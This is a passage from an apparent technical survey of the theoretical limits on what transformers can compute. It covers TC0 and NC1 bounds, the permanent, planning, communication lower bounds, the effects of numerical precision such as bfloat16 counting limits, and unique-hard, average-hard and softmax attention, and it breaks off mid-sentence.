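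Merrill and Sabharwal list "linear equalities" as a P-complete problem, but their description of the task, finding $x$ such that $Ax = b$, omits a condition. The P-complete version also requires that no entry of $x$ be negative, which makes it a form of linear programming. For example, the only solution to the equations $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 - x_2 = 3$ is $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = -1$, which doesn't meet this requirement.

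Without that requirement, the problem is probably easier. Allender states that solving systems of linear equations is complete for $\mathrm{L}^{\mathrm{C_=L}}$, the class of problems that a machine with logarithmic memory can solve given an oracle for whether the determinant of an integer matrix is zero. Circuits of depth $O(\log^2 n)$ can compute determinants, so if plain $Ax = b$ were P-complete, circuits that shallow could solve every problem in P. If TC0 ≠ NC1, transformers still cannot solve linear equations, because $\mathrm{L}^{\mathrm{C_=L}}$ contains NC1, but the weaker assumption TC0 ≠ P no longer suffices to show this.

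### Planning

Propositional planning is the problem of deciding whether some sequence of actions leads from an initial list of true/false facts to a goal. Each action has preconditions and effects. With 100 facts there are $2^{100}$ possible situations, and the shortest plan can be exponentially long. Tom Bylander showed in 1991 that the problem is PSPACE-complete.

The bound rules out planning because uniform TC0 lies within L, and L is strictly smaller than PSPACE by the space hierarchy theorem. The proof of that theorem uses a program with $n$ cells of memory that receives the text of another program, runs the other program on that same text, and returns the opposite answer. It stops the simulation if the other program loops or uses too much memory. Suppose a program with only $O(\log n)$ cells solved the same problem. Given its own text, padded with blank comments so that $n$ cells are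 enough for the simulation, it would have to return the opposite of its own answer. No such program can exist, so some problem in PSPACE is outside L, and therefore so is every PSPACE-complete problem.

The result holds even for much larger circuits. According to Allender, uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for a PSPACE-complete problem need at least $2^{n^{\varepsilon}}$ gates for some $\varepsilon > 0$, if the problem is complete under reductions that TC0 circuits can compute.

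### The permanent

The permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix has the same terms as the determinant, but all with a plus sign:

$$\mathrm{per}(A) = \sum_{\sigma} a_{1\sigma(1)}\, a_{2\sigma(2)} \cdots a_{n\sigma(n)}$$

The sum runs over all permutations $\sigma$ of the columns. For a $2 \times 2$ matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the permanent is $ad + bc$. If the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of an $n \times n$ matrix is 1 when worker $i$ can do job $j$ and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job they can do. The permanent of a $20 \times 20$ matrix has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ terms. Gaussian elimination computes the determinant quickly, but no similar method is known for the permanent. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is #P-complete.

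*The permanent requires large uniform threshold circuits* (Allender, 1999) proves, without any unproved assumption, that the permanent is outside DLOGTIME-uniform TC0, where a program can answer questions about the circuit's gates in $O(\log n)$ time. For polynomial-size circuits, a short argument shows that assuming uniform TC0 circuits could compute the permanent leads to a contradiction.

1. A question of the form "do more than half of all candidate strings pass this polynomial-time test?" translates into a permanent. Uniform TC0 circuits could therefore answer all such majority questions. These include every problem in P, since the test may ignore the candidate string, so P would equal uniform TC0.
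2. Now take a uniform majority circuit with constant depth and exponential size. A gate in its first layer asks whether most of its inputs are 1, which is a majority question, so by step 1 a polynomial-time program can find its value. The gates in the next layer then also ask majority questions about values that a polynomial-time program can compute. After constantly many layers, a polynomial-time program can find the output of the whole circuit.
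3. Finally, take a problem that a program can solve in about $2^n$ steps but not in polynomial time. The time hierarchy theorem, which has a proof similar to the one for memory, guarantees that such problems exist. Add $2^n$ filler symbols to the input. Relative to the new length, the problem is in P, and by step 1 also in uniform TC0. Relative to the original length, its circuits have constant depth and exponential size, so by step 2 a polynomial-time program can solve it. This is a contradiction.

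Step 2 depends on the strict form of uniformity, DLOGTIME. The program must look up connections in a circuit of size exponential in $n$. Under DLOGTIME uniformity, each lookup takes time logarithmic in the circuit's size, which is polynomial in $n$. With logspace-uniform circuits, a lookup needs only polynomial memory but may take exponential time. Merrill and Sabharwal's first theorem gives logspace-uniform circuits, so they rule out the permanent only on the assumption that TC0 ≠ #P. Their later DLOGTIME-uniform theorem removes the need for this assumption.

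Allender's theorem also rules out circuits somewhat larger than polynomial. It applies to every size $T(n)$ for which $T$, composed with itself any fixed number of times, still grows more slowly than $2^n$. This includes $n^{100}$ and $2^{(\log n)^3}$ but not $2^{\sqrt n}$. In an earlier version of *The Permanent Requires Large Uniform Threshold Circuits* (1997), Allender credits Caussinus, McKenzie, Thérien and Vollmer with showing that some problems built from nested majority questions need superpolynomial uniform circuits, though their proof did not identify a specific one.

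Later work relaxed the restrictions on the circuits. Koiran and Perifel showed that uniform polynomial-size threshold circuits cannot compute the permanent even if their depth grows with $n$, as long as it grows more slowly than $\log \log n$. Chen, Kabanets and Kinne, in *Lower bounds against weakly-uniform threshold circuits*, showed that polynomial-size, constant-depth threshold circuits cannot compute the permanent even if the circuit's description may include $n^{o(1)}$ arbitrary bits for each input length.

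These unconditional results concern very hard problems. Nobody has an efficient algorithm for planning or the permanent on any kind of computer, so unsurprisingly a single forward pass cannot solve them. We learn something specific about transformers when the bound excludes problems that ordinary programs solve easily, such as formula evaluation, but all of those exclusions rest on an unproved assumption.

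### Why TC0 ≠ NC1 is hard to prove

Many tasks that look sequential are in TC0. Multiplying two numbers by the school method means adding shifted copies of one of them, and a threshold circuit can add them all at once. To sort $n$ numbers, a circuit compares all pairs in parallel and counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, which gives its place in the sorted list. To check that brackets of one type are balanced, it counts the opening and closing brackets in every prefix of the string. No prefix may have more closing than opening brackets, and the totals for the whole string must be equal.

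Long division is a less obvious case, because each digit depends on the remainder from the previous step. A parallel method uses the series $1/(1-u) = 1 + u + u^2 + \dots$ and computes all the powers at once. Allender traces constant-depth threshold circuits for division to work by Beame, Cook and Hoover in 1986. Constructing those circuits took polynomial time, and a DLOGTIME-uniform version followed in 2002. A similar constant-depth method for evaluating nested Boolean formulas would put all of NC1 in TC0, but nobody has found one or proved that none exists.

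The proof that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity does not carry over to TC0. One version of the proof fixes most input bits at random. An AND gate with many inputs then almost certainly receives a 0 and becomes constant. After a few rounds, little of the circuit remains, but the parity still depends on the unfixed bits. Threshold gates do not become constant so easily. If a majority gate has 1,000 inputs and 900 of them get random values, about 450 are 1, and the outcome still depends on the other 100. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that this method fails for symmetric functions, whose value depends only on the number of 1s.

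Proving TC0 ≠ NC1 would only require showing that TC0 circuits for formula evaluation need size $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ for one fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ that works at every depth. This would suffice because a circuit can evaluate a large formula by splitting it into many small ones, so any polynomial-size TC0 family for the problem can be converted into one with nearly linear size and greater constant depth. In the known lower bounds of this form, $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the depth grows.

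Lower bounds are even weaker for non-uniform TC0, where the circuits for different input lengths may be unrelated. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time. Santhanam and Williams (2014) proved that NEXP would lie outside non-uniform TC0 if a deterministic program could distinguish threshold circuits that no input satisfies from those that at least a quarter of all inputs satisfy, slightly faster than by trying every input. Nobody had a proof without such a condition, even though NEXP is much larger than NC1.

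Belief in TC0 ≠ NC1 is also weaker than belief in P ≠ NP. Ryan Williams, who proved that NEXP is not in ACC0, published estimates that gave P = NP a 20% chance and TC0 = NC1 a 50% chance, as Lance Fortnow reported in *NP is Hard* (2018) on the blog Computational Complexity. Fortnow thought the 20% was nearly 20 points too high, but he named TC0 = NC1 as one of two collapses he could imagine, because TC0 captures constant-depth neural networks, which "look awfully powerful".

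Fortnow takes the success of neural networks as a hint that TC0 may be large, whereas the transformer literature assumes that TC0 is small and so expects transformers to fail on some problems. Merrill and Sabharwal allow for both inferences. They suggest training a transformer on a problem that theorists expect to separate TC0 from NC1. If it generalised perfectly to harder instances than those in training, this would suggest that the problem is in TC0 but would not prove it, because any test covers only finitely many lengths.

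### A hierarchical task with unknown status

*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) applies the bound to software that estimates which concepts a student has mastered. In the paper's model, concepts form a balanced tree with the basic ones at the leaves. The input specifies which leaf concepts the student has mastered, and every higher concept counts as mastered if most of its direct prerequisites are. With three prerequisites per concept and $n$ leaves, the tree has $\log_3 n$ levels. Each level needs only a small circuit of two-input gates, so the task is in NC1.

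Liu and colleagues point out that a proof that the task lies outside TC0 would separate TC0 from NC1. The reverse also holds, because a majority of three can act as an AND or an OR:

$$\mathrm{MAJ}(a, b, 0) = a \wedge b, \qquad \mathrm{MAJ}(a, b, 1) = a \vee b$$

Every NC1 problem has formulas of logarithmic depth, with negations only on the input bits. Replacing each gate with a majority gate and padding with constant subtrees turns these formulas into balanced majority trees of polynomial size. Evaluating such trees is therefore NC1-complete, and a log-precision transformer can do it for all tree sizes only if TC0 = NC1.

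Liu and colleagues prove an unconditional result for monotone threshold circuits, which have no negations or negative weights. They consider trees whose levels alternate between requiring all prerequisites and requiring any one of them. Reducing the depth of a monotone circuit for such a tree by one level can make its size exponential. The result does not transfer to transformers, because they use negative weights and general threshold circuits can solve these trees at much smaller depth.

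They also trained four-layer transformers on the majority trees. Accuracy fell from 79.7% with 27 leaves to 68.4% with 729, almost exactly matching that of a small network that was given only the fraction of mastered leaves. When training also rewarded correct answers for the subtrees, the transformers reached nearly perfect accuracy on trees with three and four levels. The obstacle at those sizes was therefore what the network learned, and the failure is not evidence for the bound.

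### Lower bounds from limited communication

*Theoretical Limitations of Multi-layer Transformer* (Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu, 2024) proves a limit on function composition without using circuit classes or assuming that any two complexity classes differ. In this problem, the prompt contains tables for several functions, and the model must compose them. For example, given a list of each person's manager and a list of each person's landlord, it must find the landlord of Ann's manager. The result applies to decoders, which are transformers with a mask that hides later positions. For every constant $L$, a decoder with $L$ layers can compose $L$ functions only if its width grows at least as fast as some fixed power of $n$.

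The argument treats stretches of the prompt as players who each know only their own part. In each layer, the players can exchange only what the attention sums carry. With $H$ heads, vectors of $d$ entries and $p$ bits per entry, this is roughly $Hdp$ bits, which Kolaitis and Sengupta call the width. The mask also prevents earlier players from receiving anything from later ones. The argument lets each player compute anything alone, so complicated local functions do not help the network. In a log-precision transformer with $H$ and $d$ fixed, the width grows only as $\log n$, so for large enough $n$ it is too small for the communication the problem requires.

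This theorem limits transformers with a particular number of layers. For constant $L$, composing $L$ functions is in TC0, because a constant-depth circuit can look up the tables one after another. Chen, Peng and Wu find that the same task becomes exponentially easier with $L + 1$ layers. The TC0 bound rules out NC1-complete problems for every constant number of layers, but only if TC0 ≠ NC1.

The result depends on the mask. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that similar lower bounds for encoders, which have no mask, would imply lower bounds for constant-depth circuits of symmetric gates, a class that includes threshold gates. They say that such a result would be a technical breakthrough.

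## Numerical precision: constant, logarithmic, polynomial and unlimited

The TC0 theorem assumes that the numbers inside a transformer have $O(\log n)$ bits for an input of length $n$, so precision grows with the input. In practice, computers use number formats of fixed length, while textbook transformers compute with real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. The upper bound can drop to AC0 with a constant number of bits, stays at TC0 with polynomially many, and fails for arbitrary real numbers. At each level of precision, the result also depends on when the computer rounds.

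### Why a fixed number of bits cannot count

Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. An implicit leading 1 brings the precision to eight significant bits. The format can represent every whole number up to 256, but only even numbers between 256 and 512, and only multiples of 4 between 512 and 1,024.

If a computer adds up ones and rounds to bfloat16 after each addition, it counts correctly to 256 and then stalls. The next sum, 257, lies halfway between 256 and 258, the nearest numbers bfloat16 can represent. The standard rule for ties rounds it to 256, so adding more ones never changes the total. In float32, which has 24 significant bits, the total stalls at $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$.

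The same thing can happen inside an attention head. Take the majority transformer from the first section, with equal scores everywhere, and give it 4,096 bits. Softmax code usually subtracts the largest score before taking exponentials, so every exponential is $e^0 = 1$. The denominator should be 4,096, but adding from left to right in bfloat16 gives 256, and each position gets weight 1/256. The weighted sum then grows by 1/256 for every 1 in the text until it reaches 1, where it stalls too. If the text contains $k$ ones, the head computes

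$$\frac{\min(k, 256)}{256} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{k}{4096}$$

The network cannot tell 256 ones from 4,096, so it cannot tell whether the ones are in the majority.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, make a similar point about Llama 2, which has a context window of 4,096 tokens and uses bfloat16. They argue that the model cannot attend uniformly to 257 tokens because bfloat16 cannot represent the number 257. They conclude that a language model may not need uniform attention to perform well.

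A longer fixed format only delays the point where the total stops growing. Any fixed format has finitely many possible totals, while the number of possible counts grows with $n$, so eventually two different counts must share a total. This does not rule out every kind of counting, because a finite set of totals could still be enough to record whether the count is odd. Ruling out this parity check requires a closer look at rounded addition.

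### Two upper bounds for constant precision

Li and colleagues treat the running total as the state of an automaton, which is finite because the total has a constant number of bits. Each new term moves the automaton from one state to the next. Some finite automata solve NC1-complete problems, as Barrington's permutations of five objects show. Rounded addition is much weaker because adding the same term to two totals and rounding both never reverses their order.

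Suppose some sequence of terms moves the total from $a$ to a larger value $b$. Starting from $b$, the same sequence must end at $b$ or higher, so repeating it never returns the total to $a$. The same argument applies when the sequence lowers the total. This rules out the cycle that a parity automaton needs, since each 1 must switch it between "even" and "odd". Classical automata theory shows that automata without such cycles have AC0 circuits.

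AC0 circuits can therefore compute the sums, and each remaining operation reads only a constant number of bits, so the whole forward pass is in AC0. The theorem covers softmax decoders with a fixed number of layers and a constant number of mantissa and exponent bits. The vectors may have polynomially many entries, and the weights may differ for each input length. Parity and majority are outside AC0, so no such transformer can recognise either at all input lengths, and this conclusion needs no unproved assumption.

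*Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) also studies a constant number of bits, but assumes that the transformer computes each average over positions exactly and rounds only the result. The paper proves that the logic FOC[+;MOD] can define every language that such a transformer recognises. A sentence of this logic can count the positions that satisfy a condition, add and compare counts, and test a position's remainder modulo a fixed number. For example, the sentence "there is a number $x$ such that exactly $x$ positions contain 0 and exactly $x$ contain 1" defines the strings with equally many 0s and 1s. The logic cannot express that one position comes before another.

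If averages are computed exactly and rounded only afterwards, a few bits are enough to recognise majority, because the counting happens in the exact sum. Let the value at a position be $+1$ for a 1 and $-1$ for a 0. On a string of odd length $n$, the average is at least $1/n$ if the ones are in the majority and at most $-1/n$ if they are not. Once $n$ exceeds 8, rounding down to a multiple of 1/8 turns $1/n$ into 0 and $-1/n$ into $-1/8$. At every odd length, the rounded average is nonnegative if the ones are in the majority and negative if they are not, even though it has only three binary places.

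Chiang and colleagues show that their transformers cannot recognise $0^n1^n$, the language of strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Their position embeddings consist of sines and cosines with rational frequencies, so they repeat every $M$ positions for some $M$. With $M = 2$, the network cannot distinguish 0011 from 1001, because both strings have one 0 and one 1 in the odd positions and one of each in the even positions. Uniform TC0 contains $0^n1^n$, so the logic is a strictly tighter bound.

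AC0 also contains $0^n1^n$. Only one string of each even length must be accepted, and a single AND gate can check it once NOT gates have inverted the first half. Majority is definable in FOC[+;MOD] but is not in AC0. So neither bound is stronger than the other, and they apply to different kinds of transformer. The transformers of Li and colleagues lose the count while adding, but their vectors can have $\log n$ or more entries, enough to write each position in binary with one bit per entry. Those of Chiang and colleagues can count but cannot tell all positions apart.

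### Why log n bits

A label that distinguishes $n$ positions needs $\log_2 n$ bits. A network can spread those bits over many entries of a vector, as in the construction by Li and colleagues, so it can distinguish positions even if each entry has very few bits.

Averaging is harder to split up this way because attention averages each entry separately. A single entry therefore needs about $\log_2 n$ bits to hold the exact fraction of 1s, as in the majority example. Merrill and Sabharwal cite uniform attention as a reason for assuming log precision.

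For $n = 65{,}536$, $\log_2 n$ is exactly 16, so a 16-bit integer can name every position. A 16-bit float cannot, because it uses some of its bits for the sign and exponent. It represents every whole number only up to 256 in bfloat16 and up to 2,048 in the older half-precision format. The exponent bits do let bfloat16 represent numbers as small as $10^{-38}$, so it can record a tiny average such as $1/n$ even when it cannot represent $n$ itself.

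### Rounding once or after every addition

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof adds the terms of an attention sum exactly and truncates the total once. Li and colleagues object that computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, $(256 + 1) + 1$ is 256, while $256 + (1 + 1)$ is 258.

A threshold circuit can add $n$ integers by counting the 1s in all columns at once only because the order of integer addition does not affect the result. If each addition starts from the rounded result of the previous one, the definition describes a chain of $n$ dependent steps. Adding in pairs, then adding the pair sums, and so on, shortens the chain to about $\log_2 n$ rounds, but the depth still grows with $n$ and the answer may change.

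The automaton argument does not extend to $O(\log n)$ bits of precision, because the depth of its AC0 circuits depends on the number of states, and the running total then has polynomially many possible values. Li and colleagues found another proof for fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent and are evenly spaced. Adding two of them gives another multiple of the same spacing, so rounding happens only when the total leaves the allowed range, and it resets the total to the nearest end of that range.

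A version with a single wall shows how a circuit can shortcut the walk. Suppose the terms are $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and the total may not exceed $B$. The final total is

$$\min\Big(\, y_1 + \dots + y_n,\;\; \min_{1 \le k \le n} \big( B + y_{k+1} + \dots + y_n \big) \Big)$$

The terms after $B$ are the steps taken since the walker may have last touched the wall. A threshold circuit can compute all these sums in parallel and select the smallest. Li and colleagues handle both walls, which proves the TC0 bound for log-precision fixed-point transformers.

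This shortcut does not work for floats because the spacing between them changes with the size of the total. The 2024 paper left open whether log-precision transformers that round floats after every addition have TC0 circuits, even with a constant number of exponent bits.

| Bits per number | One rounding, after the exact sum | Rounding after every addition |
|---|---|---|
| constant | FOC[+;MOD], with periodic position embeddings | AC0 |
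| $O(\log n)$ | TC0 | TC0 for fixed-point numbers, open for floats |

Rounding can also let a network do things it could not do with exact arithmetic. In an exact transformer without position embeddings or a mask, reordering the input tokens only reorders the outputs in the same way. In *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, Park, Park and Hwang (2026) show that a transformer that adds floats from left to right can detect order, because different orders can give different sums. It cannot detect a swap of the first two tokens, because $a + b$ and $b + a$ round to the same number, but it can recover the rest of the order when all tokens are different.

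The same paper gives lengths at which counting fails. Let $p$ be the number of stored mantissa bits, which is seven for bfloat16. Park and colleagues prove that floating-point transformers can represent every order-independent function on sequences of up to $6 \cdot 2^p - 2$ tokens, where "order-independent" means that reordering the tokens reorders the outputs in the same way. At $9 \cdot 2^p$ tokens or more, the transformers cannot represent some of these functions.

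| Format | $p$ | Adding ones stalls at | Every order-independent function up to | Not every one from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 (E4M3) | 3 | 16 | 46 tokens | 72 tokens |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 256 | 766 tokens | 1,152 tokens |
| half precision | 10 | 2,048 | 6,142 tokens | 9,216 tokens |
| float32 | 23 | 16,777,216 | 50,331,646 tokens | 75,497,472 tokens |

The network adds a number slightly larger than 1 so that it can keep counting past the point where adding 1 would no longer change the total. In bfloat16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. Repeatedly adding it gives a different total for every count up to 383, when the total reaches 512 and stops increasing. In a text of at most 766 tokens, at most one kind of token can occur more than 383 times, and the network can compute its count by subtracting the counts of all the others from the length.

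These results are consistent with the AC0 bound. The positive theorem lets the network's size depend on the input length and the number format, so it does not provide one fixed-depth transformer for all lengths. The negative theorem holds for any number of layers. It shows that the information loss, which the AC0 bound predicts only for sufficiently long inputs, can begin at about a thousand tokens. The figures apply only if the computer keeps every running total in the format listed, whereas hardware for 8-bit and 16-bit formats usually keeps running totals in a longer format.

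### Polynomial precision

The TC0 bound for log-precision transformers leaves open whether higher precision would let a transformer compute functions outside TC0. The lookup-table proof does not settle this, because its tables grow exponentially with the number of bits. Chiang instead shows that threshold circuits can perform each of the transformer's arithmetic operations directly.

Multiplying $n$ numbers is much harder in constant depth than adding them, since doing so in pairs takes $\log_2 n$ rounds. William Hesse, Eric Allender and David Barrington proved in 2002 that DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 circuits can multiply $n$ numbers of polynomially many bits. The circuits can therefore also divide, using the series of powers in the previous section.

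The usual way to multiply so many numbers in parallel is to work with remainders modulo many small primes. Modulo a prime, multiplication turns into addition of exponents. The powers of 3 modulo 7 are

$$3^1 = 3, \quad 3^2 = 2, \quad 3^3 = 6, \quad 3^4 = 4, \quad 3^5 = 5, \quad 3^6 = 1$$

To multiply 3, 4 and 6 modulo 7, a circuit looks up their exponents as powers of 3, which are 1, 4 and 3, and adds them to get 8. Exponents repeat every six steps, so 8 is equivalent to 2, and $3^2$ leaves remainder 2. This matches the actual product, 72, which also leaves remainder 2 after division by 7. If a factor is divisible by the prime, the remainder of the product is 0. The primes have only $O(\log n)$ bits, so the tables are small, and threshold gates can add the $n$ exponents. The circuit does this for enough primes to determine the product and then converts the remainders back to binary, the step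 that was the main obstacle to a uniform construction.

Chiang uses these tools to prove three theorems, each placing transformers in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. One theorem covers transformers with average-hard attention and needs no rounding. Average-hard attention involves no exponentials, so these transformers need only addition, multiplication, division and comparison. If they start with fractions, they produce only fractions, which a circuit can store as pairs of integers and compute with exactly.

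A sum of $n$ fractions can have about $n$ times as many bits as each term, so every layer can multiply the length of the integers by about $n$. For example, $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5$ has denominator 30, the product of the three denominators. With $p$-bit position embeddings and $L$ layers, the numbers have $O(p\,n^L)$ bits, which is polynomial because $L$ is fixed. The theorem requires rational weights, position embeddings of polynomially many bits, and no layer normalisation. Layer normalisation is excluded because it rescales each vector to a standard spread using a square root, which can be irrational.

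The second theorem covers softmax attention with floats of polynomially many bits. A circuit approximates an exponential $e^x$ by first writing $x$ as $k \ln 2 + r$ with $0 \le r < \ln 2$, so that $e^x = 2^k e^r$. It then adds up the first terms of

$$e^r = 1 + r + \frac{r^2}{2!} + \frac{r^3}{3!} + \dots$$

A number of terms proportional to $p$ is enough for $p$-bit accuracy. The circuit computes all the powers and factorials in parallel by iterated multiplication. Square roots have a similar series, so this theorem allows layer normalisation if it adds a small positive constant before taking the root, as real implementations do.

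Chiang adds such floats with a single rounding at the end by summing each of the blocks of similar exponents mentioned earlier exactly. The gaps between blocks are so wide that smaller blocks can affect the rounded result only when the largest block's total lies exactly halfway between two floats. With eight significant bits, for example, a block total of 257 rounds to 258 if the rest of the sum is positive and to 256 if it is negative. Besides the largest block's total, the circuit therefore needs only the sign of the second-largest block.

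Different rounding rules can lead to different expressive power, so the third theorem specifies only how far the final output may be from the exact one. For any polynomial $q(n)$, TC0 circuits can approximate the output of a softmax transformer with an error of at most $2^{-q(n)}$. The proof bounds how much errors grow as they pass through the network. The values inside the network stay below a bound that does not depend on $n$, and most operations enlarge an error by at most a constant factor. Adding $n$ numbers can enlarge it by a factor of $n$. After a fixed number of layers, the total factor is still polynomial in $n$, so starting with a polynomial number of extra bits is enough to keep the final error within $2^{-q(n)}$.

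An exact transformer recognises a language with margin $\varepsilon(n)$ if its output is above $\varepsilon(n)$ for every string of length $n$ in the language and below $-\varepsilon(n)$ for every other string of that length. If the margin is at least $2^{-q(n)}$ for some polynomial $q$, a close enough approximation has the same sign as the exact output, so the language is in TC0. The majority transformer has a far larger margin, about $1/(2n)$. Chiang notes that $O(\log n)$ bits are enough to keep the error below one over a polynomial, and suggests that transformers with a margin of that size are more realistic to study.

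A softmax transformer with ordinary weights could thus leave TC0 through precision alone only by basing its answer on differences smaller than $2^{-q(n)}$ for every polynomial $q$. No computer works with such precision, and Chiang acknowledges that even the precision in his theorems is far beyond practical use. The theorems are still valuable because they show that the TC0 bound does not depend on the log-precision assumption.

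### Arbitrary real numbers

Real weights can contain information that no algorithm can compute. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using Chaitin's number $\Omega$, the probability that a universal program halts when it reads random bits. Its one-layer transformer attends uniformly to find the fraction of 1s in a string, and accepts if the fraction is smaller than a weight equal to $\Omega$. The language it recognises is undecidable, because an algorithm that decided it could compare $\Omega$ with any fraction and so compute the digits of $\Omega$, which no algorithm can do.

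For each length $n$, a single threshold gate testing for at most $\Omega n$ ones recognises the language in this example, so the language belongs to non-uniform TC0. The only difficulty is finding the weight, or the thresholds.

The example also implies that Chiang's theorems for softmax attention must assume weights whose digits a uniform circuit family can produce. For large $n$, no fraction with denominator $n$ comes within $1/n^3$ of $\Omega$, because such a fraction would compress digits of $\Omega$ that are known to be incompressible. If the network outputs $\Omega$ minus the fraction of 1s, its margin is therefore much larger than $2^{-n}$, but its language is undecidable and so outside uniform TC0. Rational weights satisfy the assumption, as do all weights that a computer can store.

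Dooley and colleagues prove that even with arbitrary real weights, a transformer with a fixed number of layers, heads and vector entries cannot compute every yes/no function of its input. They do this by bounding its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which, given any pattern of yes/no answers, some choice of weights produces that pattern. Three inputs, for example, have eight possible patterns. For inputs of length $n$, the VC dimension is $O(n^4)$.

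Now consider symmetric functions, whose answer depends only on how often each symbol occurs. With six symbols, the number of possible combinations of counts is

$$\binom{n+5}{5}$$

The number of possible combinations of symbol counts in a string of length $n$ over six symbols is 3,003 for $n = 10$, and it grows in proportion to $n^5$. A symmetric function can assign yes or no to each combination freely. For large $n$, the number of combinations exceeds the VC dimension of a fixed-size transformer, so some assignment is impossible for every choice of weights. There are therefore symmetric functions on six symbols that no real-valued transformer of fixed size can compute at every length, even if the weights and position embeddings change with the length.

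The result does not depend on TC0 ≠ NC1 or any other conjecture. It proves that there are functions transformers cannot compute without identifying one, and these functions need not be computable at all. Non-uniform TC0 contains all of them, since a circuit can count each symbol with threshold gates and look up the answer in a table with about $n^5$ entries. A fixed-size transformer therefore cannot compute some functions that polynomial-size threshold circuits can, even with infinite precision. Dooley and colleagues show that this gap does not exist for two symbols by constructing a transformer that computes any symmetric function if its position embeddings suit that function.

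They also limit how much a transformer can read from a single real number. As $x$ increases from 0 to 1, its $k$-th binary digit changes $2^k - 1$ times. If $x$ is one input to a transformer and the other inputs are fixed, the values of $x$ that the transformer accepts form at most $2^{O(n^4)}$ separate intervals. It therefore cannot read digits whose position grows faster than $n^4$. This also explains why the prime-number construction of Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith needs an unlimited local function. Attention can pack the whole string into one number, but an ordinary feed-forward network cannot compute every function of the string from that number.

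These theorems do not include rounding as an operation, and a network that can round might read digits that a smooth function cannot isolate. Dooley and colleagues reply that engineers routinely convert trained models to lower precision without losing much accuracy, so real models do not seem to rely on rounding in this way. This is reasonable evidence about trained models, but it does not extend the theorems to every network that rounds.

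### Which regime describes deployed models

A deployed model uses a fixed number of bits per number, however long the prompt is, so the constant-precision bounds apply to its behaviour as $n$ grows without limit. These bounds are tighter than TC0. A model that rounds after every addition could not recognise majority for every input length, and one with exact sums and periodic position embeddings could recognise only languages definable in FOC[+;MOD].

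At the context lengths people use, log precision is often a better description than constant precision. Naming one of 128,000 positions takes only 17 bits. A running count in float32 can go past 16 million, so a model that adds in float32 and rounds the result to bfloat16 need not stall anywhere in its context. Its format is fixed but has enough bits for the numbers that the log-precision proof needs. This changes if the hardware keeps the totals in 16 or 8 bits, where Park and colleagues' limits fall well within ordinary prompt lengths.

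In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) argue that theorists should let the size of the network grow and keep the precision almost fixed. They point out that practical models round to 16 or even 8 bits, often with little effect on performance, and gain capacity from more layers and longer vectors. In their constructions, depth and width grow with the logarithm of the context length, while the mantissas have constant length and the exponents grow extremely slowly. They estimate that bfloat16 is enough for these networks up to contexts of about $10^{38}$ tokens. So few bits are enough because each attention head retrieves a value from one position, or from several positions with the same value, and never has to average many different values. Since the depth grows, the bounds for fixed-depth transformers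 do not apply to the family as a whole.

One experiment compared the effects of precision and depth by training small transformers to write out the steps of a search algorithm before giving the solution to a Sudoku puzzle. Six-layer models trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens became unreliable well before that length. Switching from bfloat16 to float32 made almost no difference, while adding two layers largely solved the problem. The experiment covers only one task, and it involves intermediate steps and training, which the single-pass theorems do not address. The task also requires no counting over long texts, where a short mantissa would do the most harm.

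## Attention type: unique-hard, average-hard and softmax

Besides precision, theorems about transformers differ in how an attention head turns its scores into weights. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the scores that one head computes at one position, and let $M$ be the set of positions with the highest score. The literature uses three rules for the weight $\alpha_j$ of position $j$:

$$\text{unique-hard:}\quad \alpha_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = \min M \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

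$$\text{average-hard:}\quad \alpha_j = \begin{cases} 1/|M| & \text{if } j \in M \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$\text{softmax:}\quad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

Take three positions with scores (2, 2, 0) and values 1, 0 and 1. The first two positions tie, and each rule treats the tie differently:

| Rule | Weights | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|
| unique-hard | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
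| average-hard | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| softmax | (0.468, 0.468, 0.063) | 0.532 |

Strobl and colleagues call unique-hard attention "leftmost-hard", and average-hard attention is also known as "saturated attention". Strobl and colleagues point out that some authors have used plain "hard attention" for unique-hard attention and others for average-hard. Whether it is true that hard-attention transformers cannot count therefore depends on which meaning a paper uses.

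### Unique-hard attention stays in AC0

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Michael Hahn, 2019) proved that transformers with unique-hard attention cannot recognise parity. The proof adapts the method of fixing input bits used for AC0 circuits. Each head reads only its top-scoring position, so an adversary can fix a small fraction of the bits so that the heads keep selecting fixed positions. The output then depends on at most a constant number of the remaining bits, whereas parity depends on all of them.

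Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, proved that every language recognised by a unique-hard attention transformer is in AC0. Their theorem allows real numbers of unlimited precision and arbitrary score and local functions. The proof works because only a few different vectors can occur for inputs of a given length, however complicated the numbers in them are.

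At the input layer, a vector depends only on the token, its position and $n$. In a layer with $H$ heads, the new vector depends only on the old one and the $H$ vectors that the heads select. A circuit can therefore replace each vector with a record of what went into it. With $s$ bits per token, the record after $k$ layers has

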